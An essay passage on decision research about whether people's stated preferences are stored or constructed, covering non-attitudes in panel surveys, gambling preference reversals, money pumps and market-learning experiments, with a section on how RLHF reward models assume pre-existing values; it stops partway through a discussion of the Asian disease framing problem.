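# Constructed Preferences and the Valuation of Unprecedented Outcomes

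## What it means for a valuation to exist before the question

One of the longest disputes in decision research, the study of how people judge and choose, is about where stated preferences come from. In standard economic theory, people already have preferences and reveal them when they make a choice or answer a question. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which equivalent questions lead people to opposite preferences, and many have concluded that people often form a preference while they answer. These are called constructed preferences, to distinguish them from stored preferences, which people hold before the question and report in reply.

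The difference matters most for unprecedented outcomes, meaning those that the person valuing them has neither experienced nor considered and that have no market price or settled custom. AI systems can produce such outcomes, and developers train these systems on people's ratings of what the systems produce.

Suppose an AI system designs a spoken language that the children of one town pick up in a month and their parents cannot follow. An interviewer describes this to Ana, who lives elsewhere and has never heard of anything like it, and asks her to rate it from 0 (as bad as possible) to 100 (as good as possible). After a few seconds she says 35. She could have arrived at the same answer in three ways. She may be reporting a dislike that she would also have felt if she had heard the description last week. She may have formed the rating in those few seconds from whatever the description brought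 to mind. Or she may have no view and have said a number because the interviewer was waiting for one, in which case her answer is a non-attitude.

Ana's rating expresses a valuation, which is how good or bad a person considers an outcome. She could also have expressed it as a choice, a ranking or a price. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a valuation.

### Three umpires and a middle view

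In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic quotes a baseball joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of value. On the first view, values exist, like body temperature, and people perceive them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, eliciting a value creates it. Tversky and Thaler thought the experiments fit the third view best, and Slovic's own review reaches the same conclusion.

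The joke leaves out, though, that the pitch has a path through the air before the umpire calls it. His call settles whether the pitch counts as a strike, but it is a judgment about that path.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who worked with Slovic for many years, has defended roughly this position. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ana's basic values might include closeness between parents and children, the freedom of the young, and pleasure in learning. She held those before the interviewer arrived, but she had not yet judged how they add up for this language in this town. There is some reason to think that basic values are steadier than the preferences constructed from them. *Time after time,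 the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* used life values as its test material because they are typically stable and take years to change fundamentally.

Fischhoff (2006), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides any evaluation into four steps: specifying the valuation question, understanding its terms, articulating a value for that question from more general basic values, and expressing the value in a public form. The dispute is over how much happens in the third step. If preferences are stored, Ana had little or nothing to articulate, and any trouble with her 35 arose when she turned a feeling into a number. People who think preferences are constructed place most of the work, and most of the trouble, in the third step.

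Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, reach a similar middle position from the psychology of memory. They argue that people form a preference by searching memory for past reactions to similar things, and that what they find depends on what is easiest to recall at that moment. Preferences are therefore neither fixed nor built from first principles each time. They describe an experiment in a supermarket that played French music on some days and German music on others. Each country's wine sold better on the days its music played, though most shoppers denied that the music had affected them. The shoppers presumably had tastes in wine already, and the music changed which parts of those tastes came to mind. Ana has no memory of AI-made languages to search, so she must fall back on things that resemble them, such as teenage slang or a grandparent's dialect. Which of these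 she recalls will depend largely on how the interviewer describes the languages.

An interviewer who believes in stored preferences will try to be neutral. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, calls it an "article of faith" among students of value that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. It warns that when people do not know what they want, questioning can add random error by confusing them, add systematic error by hinting at a correct answer, and make judgements too extreme by suggesting a clarity that nobody has. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, concludes that people who design surveys about unfamiliar goods should work as architects of a defensible value rather than as archaeologists uncovering one.

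### Invariance

The dispute can be tested because theories of rational choice require procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking give the same order of preference. Slovic illustrates this with weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, a person can put them on the two sides of a pan balance or weigh each one separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same answer. Choosing directly between two options is like using the pan balance, and rating or pricing each one separately is like using the sliding scale, so a person with settled preferences should rank the options the same way under both methods. A preference reversal occurs when someone prefers A to B under one method and B to A under an equivalent one.

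Description invariance is the matching requirement that equivalent descriptions of the options should give the same order of preference. Minced beef that is 90 per cent lean is also 10 per cent fat, so a shopper who ranks it above chicken under one label should do so under the other. A change of preference caused by redescribing the same options is a framing effect. Both requirements matter in economics because, as Slovic points out, nobody can represent a person's preferences as maximising utility (the theory's measure of value) without them.

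Two questions about the value of the same outcome may seem equivalent when they are not. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get something, and willingness to accept is the least the person would take to give it up or put up with it. Ana could name the most she would pay to keep the new language out of her town, or the least she would take to let it in. Even if she had a perfectly clear stored value, the two figures might differ, because her savings limit what she can pay but not what she can demand. A gap between the two prices is therefore weak evidence of construction. The gap can also have a psychological source. Weber and Johnson suggest that a homeowner naming a selling price first searches memory for the house's good points, while a buyer starts with the drawbacks, and that whatever comes up first interferes with recalling the rest.

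### A notation

Let $x$ be an outcome and $m$ a method of asking, which covers the wording, the response scale, the order of the questions and anything else the interviewer controls. Let $e$ be random error and $r$ the answer a person gives. The three possibilities for Ana's 35 then look like this:

- stored preference: $r = g_m(v(x)) + e$
- constructed preference: $r = f(x, m) + e$
- non-attitude: $r = e$

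In the formula for a stored preference, $v(x)$ is the value the person already had, and $g_m$ is the distortion the method introduces. $g_m$ is always increasing, so a higher value gives a higher answer, error aside. Some methods may stretch the scale, squeeze it or push every answer upwards. The formula for a constructed preference has no separate $v(x)$ for the method to distort, because the outcome and the method produce the valuation together. The formula for a non-attitude doesn't include $x$ at all, so Ana would have been as likely to say 35 about anything else.

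A stored $v(x)$ for something Ana has never imagined would have to be a rule or disposition that already covers cases she has not met, rather than an entry on a list. Some economists make a similar assumption when they suppose that parties to a contract can forecast their payoffs from events they cannot describe. Arithmetic suggests how this could work. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 23 has no stored answer, but the answer is already fixed at 391, whether the person uses paper or an abacus. If Ana's basic values settle her verdict on the language as firmly as that, she constructs the verdict on the spot, but it does not vary with $m$. For most purposes, such a valuation is as good as a stored one. The problem arises when her basic values leave the verdict open and the method determines it.

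A changed order is stronger evidence of construction than a shifted number. If Ana gives an outcome 35 on one questionnaire and 50 on another, both numbers could be distortions of one stored value, just as a room can be at 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Such distortions would not change how she ranks two outcomes. If $v(x) > v(y)$, then $g_m(v(x)) > g_m(v(y))$ for every $m$, because $g_m$ is increasing.

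Random error can flip a single comparison between two outcomes of nearly equal value. But if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for both outcomes, $x$ will still get the higher answer at least half the time, whatever the method. A person who mostly puts $x$ first under one method and mostly puts $y$ first under another does not fit the formula for a stored preference. Researchers can rarely ask one person often enough to see this, so they look for reversals that run overwhelmingly in one direction across many people. Such a pattern is good evidence, though it doesn't fully rule out noise.

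A defender of stored values could reply that the method may distort some outcomes more than others. A question in dollars, for example, might inflate the answer for any outcome that has a dollar figure in it. The answer is then $v(x) + b(x, m) + e$, where the bias $b$ depends on both the outcome and the method, and so can change the order of the outcomes. This reply is coherent, but anyone can split any $f(x, m)$ into a value and a bias by picking one method and declaring its answers free of bias. Without an independent reason to trust that method, $v$ is only a name for the answers it produces.

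### Why a reversal does not prove that nothing was there

A failure of invariance is evidence against a single complete set of stored values. Some basis for the person's answer could still have existed in their mind before the question, and it could have taken several forms.

The person may have answered a different question from the one asked. *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, 1999) points out that people who misunderstand or mistrust a proposal may evaluate a different offer from the one in front of them. People who face a bare survey question also tend to add details until it seems real enough to answer. Ana may have assumed that the children stop speaking their parents' language. A fuller description might rule that out and raise her rating to 60. The two ratings would then concern different outcomes, and she could have had a settled attitude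 to each.

A person may also know how she ranks outcomes without knowing how much she values each one. Gregory and colleagues hold that people have strong values for many things that aren't sold in markets, but don't hold those values as numbers, especially not as sums of money. When an interviewer asks such a person for a figure, she has to invent one. If she invents figures for two outcomes separately, the figures may rank them in the wrong order, even though she would have ranked them without hesitation if she had seen them side by side.

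Ana may instead hold only a range of values for each outcome. Suppose she values the language between 30 and 70, and another outcome between 45 and 55. A method that emphasizes the attractions might produce 65 for the language and 54 for the other outcome, while one that emphasizes the dangers might produce 35 and 47, reversing their order. But neither method could have ranked the language below an outcome she values between 5 and 10, so her valuation had limits before anyone asked.

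More radical positions question economic theory's assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who doubts this because people pursue many goals with no common measure, so their ordering may be partial and there may be no quantity for them to maximise. Walasek and Brown (2023) similarly argue that no universal scale of value exists, and that people can compare options only by a specific "covering value", which may reflect a goal or a current state. Ana might rank the language low for family closeness and high for children's delight, and have no overall ranking. If so, a change of wording that moves her attention from closeness to delight in effect gives her a new question. An experiment on reversals alone probably could not distinguish this from ordinary construction.

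### Non-attitudes in repeated surveys

The best-known evidence that people answer questions on which they have no view comes from political science. Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers put the same policy questions to the same Americans three times, about two years apart. Converse reports in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that, on a typical question, only about 65 per cent took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If some people always repeated their answer and everyone else tossed a coin, this implies that only about 30 per cent had a stable opinion, since 30 per cent plus half of the remaining 70 per cent makes 65 per cent.

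Philip Converse had a good argument against the idea that people had simply changed their minds. If opinions drift, a recent answer should predict the next one better than an older answer does. But in his data, answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. He concluded that the public consisted of a core with fixed opinions, who reported a $v(x)$, and a remainder who answered at random, supplying only $e$.

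Smith (1981) explains what the idea predicts in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate. Anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must belong to the random group, so among switchers the second answer should not correlate with the third. The data fitted the model almost perfectly on one issue, whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Other issues fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group who had truly changed their minds.

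Critics including the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that people had stable attitudes which vague survey questions measured badly, and Robert Erikson's reanalysis of the same interviews led him to reject the strict two-group model. Converse already had a partial answer. He had found that people who expressed concern about an issue in their own words elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question on that issue. A question that works for interested people is not simply a bad one, though it might be a mediocre one that they can understand despite its flaws.

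In *The Strength of Issues*, the most substantial later reply, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as moral issues or government's role in the economy, and much of the instability went away. Averaging shrinks $e$, so if people had been answering entirely at random, no stable differences between them would have been left. This is strong evidence that people had some attitudes before they were asked, but averaging recovers only a general leaning. A person can have a firm leaning on government's role in the economy and no settled view on who should build power stations, which is roughly what Fischhoff's account of basic values implies.

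The argument is not over. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate*, a Harvard paper found that neither non-attitudes nor badly made questions explain why about 23 per cent of answers flip when people are asked again. That rate is close to the midpoint of 22 per cent for a 1948 panel survey.

Smith also points out that Converse's descriptions of a non-attitude cover people who have no idea what the question is about, and seem to cover people who understand it, have never considered it, and give a sincere opinion on the spot. Smith concludes that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum. In the notation, though, someone in the second group has a constructed preference, because the answer depends on $x$. Ana could be in that group and still give an informative answer.

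Some non-attitudes disappear when people are offered "don't know" as an answer. In one experiment that Smith describes, 4.7 per cent of people said "don't know" when they had to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 22.4 per cent when the interviewer offered that answer. Ana's scale from 0 to 100 had no such option.

### Four tests

To help tell the possibilities apart, a researcher can ask the same question again later, change its wording, change the response scale, or check whether the answer predicts what the person does.

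| Test | Stored preference | Constructed preference | Non-attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, later | Same answer, apart from error | Same answer if the same considerations come to mind | No link with the earlier answer |
| Other wording | Same order | Order can change | No order beyond chance |
| Another response scale | Same order, though numbers may shift | Order can change | No order beyond chance |
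| Behaviour | Answer predicts it | Answer predicts it best where the situation resembles the question | Answer does not predict it |

Asking again later is the easiest test to run, and it can expose a non-attitude. But if the method stays the same, it cannot distinguish a stored preference from a constructed one, because $f(x, m)$ gives the same result whenever $x$ and $m$ are unchanged. A different answer is ambiguous too. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, which analyzes repeated surveys, suggests that the safe assumption is that a changed answer will not last, so a single change is weak evidence of a new conviction.

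Asking about an outcome can also create the valuation that a later test detects. Weber and Johnson describe research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. If Ana gives 35 again next month, or signs a petition against the language, the first interview may be the reason. This problem is especially serious for unprecedented outcomes, because people often first encounter one when they are asked about it. The remedy is to compare Ana with people who were not interviewed.

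Changes of wording and response scale are more informative tests because order is hard to distort. But they work only if the two versions are equivalent, and even a careful researcher may struggle to be sure of that with an outcome as strange as the AI-made language.

### Preferences in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method in which developers train an AI model towards outputs that people rate or rank highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual steps: people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and they then adjust the AI model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The standard link between judgements and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns a latent value $v(x)$ to each output and gives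 the probability that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ as

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{\exp(v(x))}{\exp(v(x)) + \exp(v(y))}$$

Equal values give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 about 88 per cent. Training the reward model means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula therefore assumes that every output has a value before anyone compares it with another, and it has no term for $m$. If people have no view of two outputs and choose at random, the fitted values come out equal, just as they would if people had thought hard and judged the outputs equally good. If people construct their preferences, the fitted values include any effect of the task's wording and layout. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that raters often contradict themselves, argue that developers should check whether the answers are preferences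 before working out how to combine them.

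## Gambles that people choose one way and price the other

The best-known preference reversals involve small cash bets, whose outcomes are far from unprecedented. Participants have handled money before, and the experimenter tells them the odds and the prizes. If people have stored preferences for anything, these bets are a good place to look for them.

In 1968 Slovic and a fellow psychologist, Sarah Lichtenstein, noticed that the prices people put on bets depended mostly on the sums of money, while their choices between bets depended more on the chances of winning and losing. If so, two bets could be designed so that a person would choose the one with better odds but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. This worked with students in a laboratory, so they tried it in a casino.

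### The Las Vegas experiment

A professional dealer ran a betting game for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, using a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 complete games by 44 volunteers, who included seven casino dealers, an Air Force pilot and a sheep rancher. Players bought their own chips, mostly at 5 or 10 cents each, and a game could last four hours.

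One pair of bets looked like this:

- P bet (P for probability): an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- Dollar bet: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both are worth 9 chips on average:

$$\frac{11}{12}\times 12-\frac{1}{12}\times 24=\frac{132-24}{12}=9$$

$$\frac{2}{12}\times 79-\frac{10}{12}\times 5=\frac{158-50}{12}=9$$

In the first half of the game, players chose which bet in each pair to play. In the second half, they saw the bets one at a time. The dealer told them that they owned the bet and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. The game then produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the player had to play it. This rule rewards honest pricing, because a player who values a bet at 9 chips will miss an offer of 12 by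 asking for 14, and may have to sell for 7 by asking for 6.

Players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often, but Slovic reports that they set a higher selling price on the dollar bet about 88 per cent of the time, and that 87 per cent of those who had chosen the P bet did so. A player's choice therefore barely predicted which bet the player would price higher. Across all the favourable pairs, players priced the dollar bet higher in 81 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the P bet, but priced the P bet higher in only 10 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the dollar bet.

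Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether players asked high prices out of a bargaining habit, or because they wanted to keep the bets and play them. They included mirror-image bets with wins and losses swapped, which most players would pay to avoid. A player who wanted to play more bets would have offered little to get rid of these. But players offered a lot to avoid the dollar bet, with its large possible loss, and in 76 per cent of the cases where they had chosen that bet, they gave the P bet the better price. This figure is less reliable than the one for favourable bets, because the analysis left out about a third of the responses, mostly cases where a player liked one bet in a pair and disliked the other.

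### The money pump

A person with this pattern of preferences can lose money without ever placing a bet. In an interview after one of the laboratory experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic record how Lichtenstein demonstrated this to a student. He had priced a dollar bet, with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points, at 550 points. He had priced a P bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, at 400. Asked three times to choose between them, he took the P bet every time. She proposed these trades:

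1. He buys the dollar bet from her for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He swaps it for the P bet, which he says he would rather play.
3. He sells her the P bet for 401 points, one more than his price.

He is now 149 points poorer and owns neither bet, so she can start again. The student laughed and agreed that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't find one he wanted to change. Pricing the dollar bet below 400 would have misstated what it was worth to him, and he would still have been happier playing the P bet.

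Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, report interviews with eleven students from this experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

The pump's first step is weak because it treats a selling price as a buying price. Someone who wants 550 points to sell the dollar bet but would pay only 390 for it can stop the cycle. In another of the laboratory experiments, students named the most they would pay for each bet. They priced the dollar bet higher in about 51 per cent of the cases where they chose the P bet, compared with 83 per cent in the experiment with selling prices. Asking for selling prices therefore seems to enlarge the effect but not create it.

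Lichtenstein and Slovic did not conclude that the students were foolish. Rough methods of pricing save effort, and people rarely try to exploit them. The money pump proves that a person cannot safely act on all three valuations at once, but it does not show which of them, if any, the person held beforehand.

### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that reversals threatened the theory of choice. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws that would have made the effect irrelevant to economics. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly.

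Grether and Plott still found reversals when they offered special incentives, controlled for income and task order, let people say they were indifferent, tested for bargaining habits and had economists run the sessions. Other economists raised the stakes, and one, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but a substantial number persisted.

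### Finding the source of the inconsistency

A reversal could arise in two ways. The person's preferences might be intransitive, meaning that the person prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Or procedure invariance might fail, so that someone who prices a bet at 14 chips would not treat it as equal to 14 chips when choosing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by including a fixed amount of cash among the options.

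Suppose a player chooses the P bet over the dollar bet but prices the P bet at 8 chips and the dollar bet at 14. To locate the inconsistency, the experimenter picks an amount between the two prices, say 11 chips, and asks the player to choose between that amount and each bet in turn.

| Dollar bet or 11 chips? | P bet or 11 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet | 11 chips | The prices agree with the choices, and the choices run in a circle |
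| 11 chips | 11 chips | The price of the dollar bet was too high |
| Dollar bet | P bet | The price of the P bet was too low |
| 11 chips | P bet | Both prices were wrong |

Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40 and 50 per cent. About 90 per cent of the reversals came from a failure of procedure invariance and only about 10 per cent from intransitive preferences. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from overpricing the dollar bet alone. These results count against theories that keep procedure invariance by giving up transitivity, as regret theory does.

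"Too high" here means only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied. Slovic warns against taking such labels to mean that choices show people's true preferences and prices are biased.

### Why prices and choices differ

Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the prize and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not by enough. The student in the interview priced his P bet at its full prize of 400 points, though he had a small chance of losing 100. He defended his price of 550 for the other bet as roughly a third of the prize, which ignores the likely loss.

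If matching units cause the overpricing, reversals should become less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by giving people some bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. Reversals fell from 41 per cent with cash prizes to 24 per cent with the others. Schkade and Johnson used a computer program to record how long people looked at each piece of information. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference.

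Compatibility also explains reversals in which the outcomes are certain. Tversky and colleagues offered people either 1,600 dollars in a year and a half or 2,500 dollars in five years. In a direct choice, 74 per cent took the earlier payment. But when people named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

Reversals are still common at 24 per cent, so compatibility cannot fully explain them. The prominence hypothesis, that people give the most important feature extra weight when they choose, also helps explain them. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic tested it with a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives.

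Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The more expensive programme cost 55 million dollars, so a person who filled in 30 million for it evidently thought 55 million was too much and should choose the cheaper one. By this reasoning, only 4 per cent of people favoured the programme that saved more lives. People who choose need a reason, and saving lives is a strong one, whereas people who fill in a number have to decide how much money a life is worth. With bets, the chance of winning corresponds to the lives saved. Similar reversals appear outside gambling, such as when people compare cleaner air with a better computer.

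Slovic had found something similar in 1975. People adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until both seemed equally good. In a later session, they chose between the matched options. If they had been indifferent, their choices should have been close to random, but they tended to take the option that was better on the more important feature.

Even when people see only one option at a time, their preferences depend on how they are asked to answer. Ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on its probabilities, as choices do, and people often rate one bet higher but put a higher price on the other. Differences between ratings and rankings of AI outputs may therefore come partly from the way people answer, not only from whether they see one output or two.

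A defender of stored preferences already allows for a bias $b(x, m)$ in questions about money, and scale compatibility could be that bias. Prominence is harder to explain this way, because choices seem to have their own bias. The players in Las Vegas presumably wanted more chips and better odds before the game began, but they may not have settled how much of one they would trade for the other.

### Does practice uncover preferences?

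People may have such a rate but need practice to find it. Plott, who had failed to remove the effect in 1979, later took this position. His discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have consistent preferences but may act on them badly in an unfamiliar task. If so, reversals are mistakes due to inexperience, and repeated decisions with incentives and feedback should reveal the consistent preferences.

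Some experiments support Plott. Slovic credits Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether, with finally eliminating reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) looks more closely at what people learned in these markets.

Chu and Chu put inconsistent participants through real money pumps. The participants soon stopped reversing, and this carried over to new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren later found that it also carried over to hypothetical bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered their price for the dollar bet. In a further study, people who had been through a pump also put lower values on other low-probability bets, outside the reversal task. They may have learned a general caution about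 long shots rather than anything about their own preferences. Loomes and colleagues add that consumers rarely meet an open money pump in daily life, except in confidence tricks.

Cox and Grether ran repeated auctions in which the seller with the lowest asking price sold the bet and received the second-lowest asking price. If five sellers ask for 4, 6, 9, 12 and 15 chips, the announced price is 6, well below the median of 9. Sellers who take that price as a hint about the bet's value will ask for less next time. The hint should most affect the dollar bet, whose value people are least sure of, so reversals could disappear without anyone discovering a preference. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

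If practice uncovers preferences, people should become more consistent even when the market doesn't push their prices in one direction. Loomes and colleagues tested this with 175 students, using auctions that set the price at the median bid or asking price. The P bet gave an 81 per cent chance of winning £4, and the dollar bet a 19 per cent chance of winning £18. Students bought and sold each bet over six rounds, learned the market price after every round and chose between the bets at the end. The table shows how many were inconsistent.

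| Pattern | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P bet, higher selling price for dollar bet | 49 | 42 |
| Chose dollar bet, higher selling price for P bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose P bet, higher buying price for dollar bet | 39 | 41 |
| Chose dollar bet, higher buying price for P bet | 10 | 12 |

With selling prices, the reversals became less one-sided but no less frequent, and with buying prices almost nothing changed. Among the 58 students whose asking prices for both bets were close to the market price in the last round, 17 still made the usual reversal and 5 made the opposite one. A defender of Plott might expect the effect to fade mainly in this group, because a market corrects only those mistakes that cost people money.

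The students did learn something from the auctions. At market prices, the gap between what sellers asked and what buyers offered for the dollar bet fell from £1.65 to £0.20. Loomes and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people not to bargain, and perhaps to mind less about giving something up. Feedback does not teach them that they have given a prize too much weight, because nothing in the market shows them this.

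Students made the choice only once and never saw the bets played between rounds. Repeating the choice would probably not have reduced the usual reversals. Other experiments have found that people become more cautious over a long series of choices, which would favour the P bet and increase reversals.

If practice uncovers a preference, it should also stop changing people's answers once they are consistent. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual reversals, but further experience produced the opposite reversal, in which people chose the dollar bet and priced the P bet higher. People showed little sign of copying earlier prices and instead lowered their bids after bad results. Because the dollar bet usually loses, this habit could keep pushing its price down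 well past the point where choices and prices agree.

The best evidence for Plott comes from a different kind of practice. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) let people watch the bets being played before they made any decisions, and this removed the reversals. Perhaps people who have only read about a 2/12 chance do not yet grasp what they are valuing. But watching a bet lose repeatedly could also help create a preference, so the result doesn't show that one already existed. Ana couldn't practice this way before giving her rating, because she couldn't watch a hundred towns acquire an AI-made language.

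### Random error and imprecise values

Another defence keeps stored preferences and attributes the reversals to mistakes. Suppose a share $p$ of people truly prefer the P bet. Everyone has a chance $r$ of choosing the wrong bet and a chance $s$ of pricing the two bets in the wrong order. The usual reversal (choosing the P bet but pricing the dollar bet higher) then has probability

$$p(1-r)s+(1-p)r(1-s)$$

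and the opposite reversal has probability

$$pr(1-s)+(1-p)(1-r)s$$

The probability of the usual reversal exceeds that of the opposite one by $(2p-1)(s-r)$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the P bet, $r$ is the error rate in choosing and $s$ is the error rate in pricing. If most people prefer the P bet and pricing is more error-prone than choosing, stable preferences will produce more reversals of the usual kind. With $p=0.8$, $r=0.05$ and $s=0.4$, for example, the usual reversal has a probability of 31 per cent and the opposite one 10 per cent. A one-sided pattern is therefore weaker evidence that preferences are constructed than it looks.

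Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tried this model on their laboratory data. In the largest experiment, 42.5 per cent of responses were reversals of the usual kind and 3.1 per cent were of the opposite kind. To fit the full set of responses, $p(1-p)$ would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. The closest to the limit was 0.27, from the experiment with real bets.

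The Las Vegas pair is also hard for the model to explain. Players split about evenly between the two bets, which in this model means either that half of them truly preferred each bet or that every choice was a coin toss. If half had truly preferred each bet, the prices would have split evenly too, and they didn't. Coin tosses would fit the figures for that pair but not the laboratory evidence. Students in the laboratory chose the P bet 73 per cent of the time when the dollar bet carried the larger loss and 34 per cent of the time when the P bet did, so their choices depended on the bets.

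Later work has given error a larger role. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined existing experiments and found that when the incentives reward truthful answers, stable preferences plus error fit the data as well as any model could. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* adds that such a model fails for purely hypothetical bets but holds when experimenters play the bets out, even if nobody gets paid. These results seriously weaken the case that every reversal reflects a constructed preference. However, in the model above, a one-sided pattern requires one method to be noisier than the other, and these results don't explain why it would be. Collins and James (2015) conclude that the response method and random choice together explain reversals.

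Pricing might be noisier partly because people have only a rough idea of what a bet is worth, just as Ana had only a range for the language. Loomes and colleagues describe an account like this by Butler and Loomes. The P bet in Las Vegas could not be worth more than its prize of 12 chips, so a player might think anything from 7 to 11 was a fair price. The dollar bet had a prize of 79, and the same player might accept anything from 5 to 25 for it. If the player picks a figure at random from each range, the dollar bet will get the higher price 80 per cent of the time, even if the player would choose the P bet when offered both.

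It is still unclear how close people are to indifference when they reverse. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues found in *Preference Reversals* (2015) that choices involved in reversals take longer than other choices, as one would expect if people found them difficult. But people can evidently feel sure of a choice that their prices contradict. The students in the 1971 experiment reported about equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed. On a scale from 1 to 4, those who chose the P bet rated the strength of their preference 3.10 on average when they later priced the dollar bet higher and 3.06 when they didn't.

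If people do have ranges, small changes in the method should be able to move their answers within them. *How false feedback influences decision‐makers' risk preferences* (Kusev, 2022) cites an experiment in which people compared a gamble with a series of sure amounts. Switching between even and logarithmic spacing of those amounts was enough to reverse people's preferences about risk.

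## A disease outbreak described in two ways, and works labelled as made by AI

Someone who believes in stored preferences could blame the results of the gambling experiments on pricing, since people switched between choosing and pricing, and most people rarely have to put a price on a bet. They can't explain framing effects this way, because people make the same kind of choice each time and only the description of the options changes.

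The most famous example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group, of 152 people, saw these options:

- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: there is one chance in three that 600 people will be saved, and two chances in three that no people will be saved.

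A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with these options:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is one chance in three that nobody will die, and two chances in three that 600 people will die.

Programmes C and D are programmes A and B reworded. But 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22 per cent of the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university staff and physicians.

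### A movable reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, a state they treat as neutral. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) identifies the reference point behind each wording. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which the disease kills all 600, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which nobody has died, so every death is a loss.

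The theory adds that value grows more and more slowly as an outcome moves away from the reference point in either direction. Saving the first 200 people feels like a bigger gain than saving another 200, and the first 200 deaths feel worse than the next 200. If value grows with the square root of the number of lives, for example, the comparison for gains is

$$\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1 \quad\text{against}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600}\approx 8.2$$

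and the comparison for losses is

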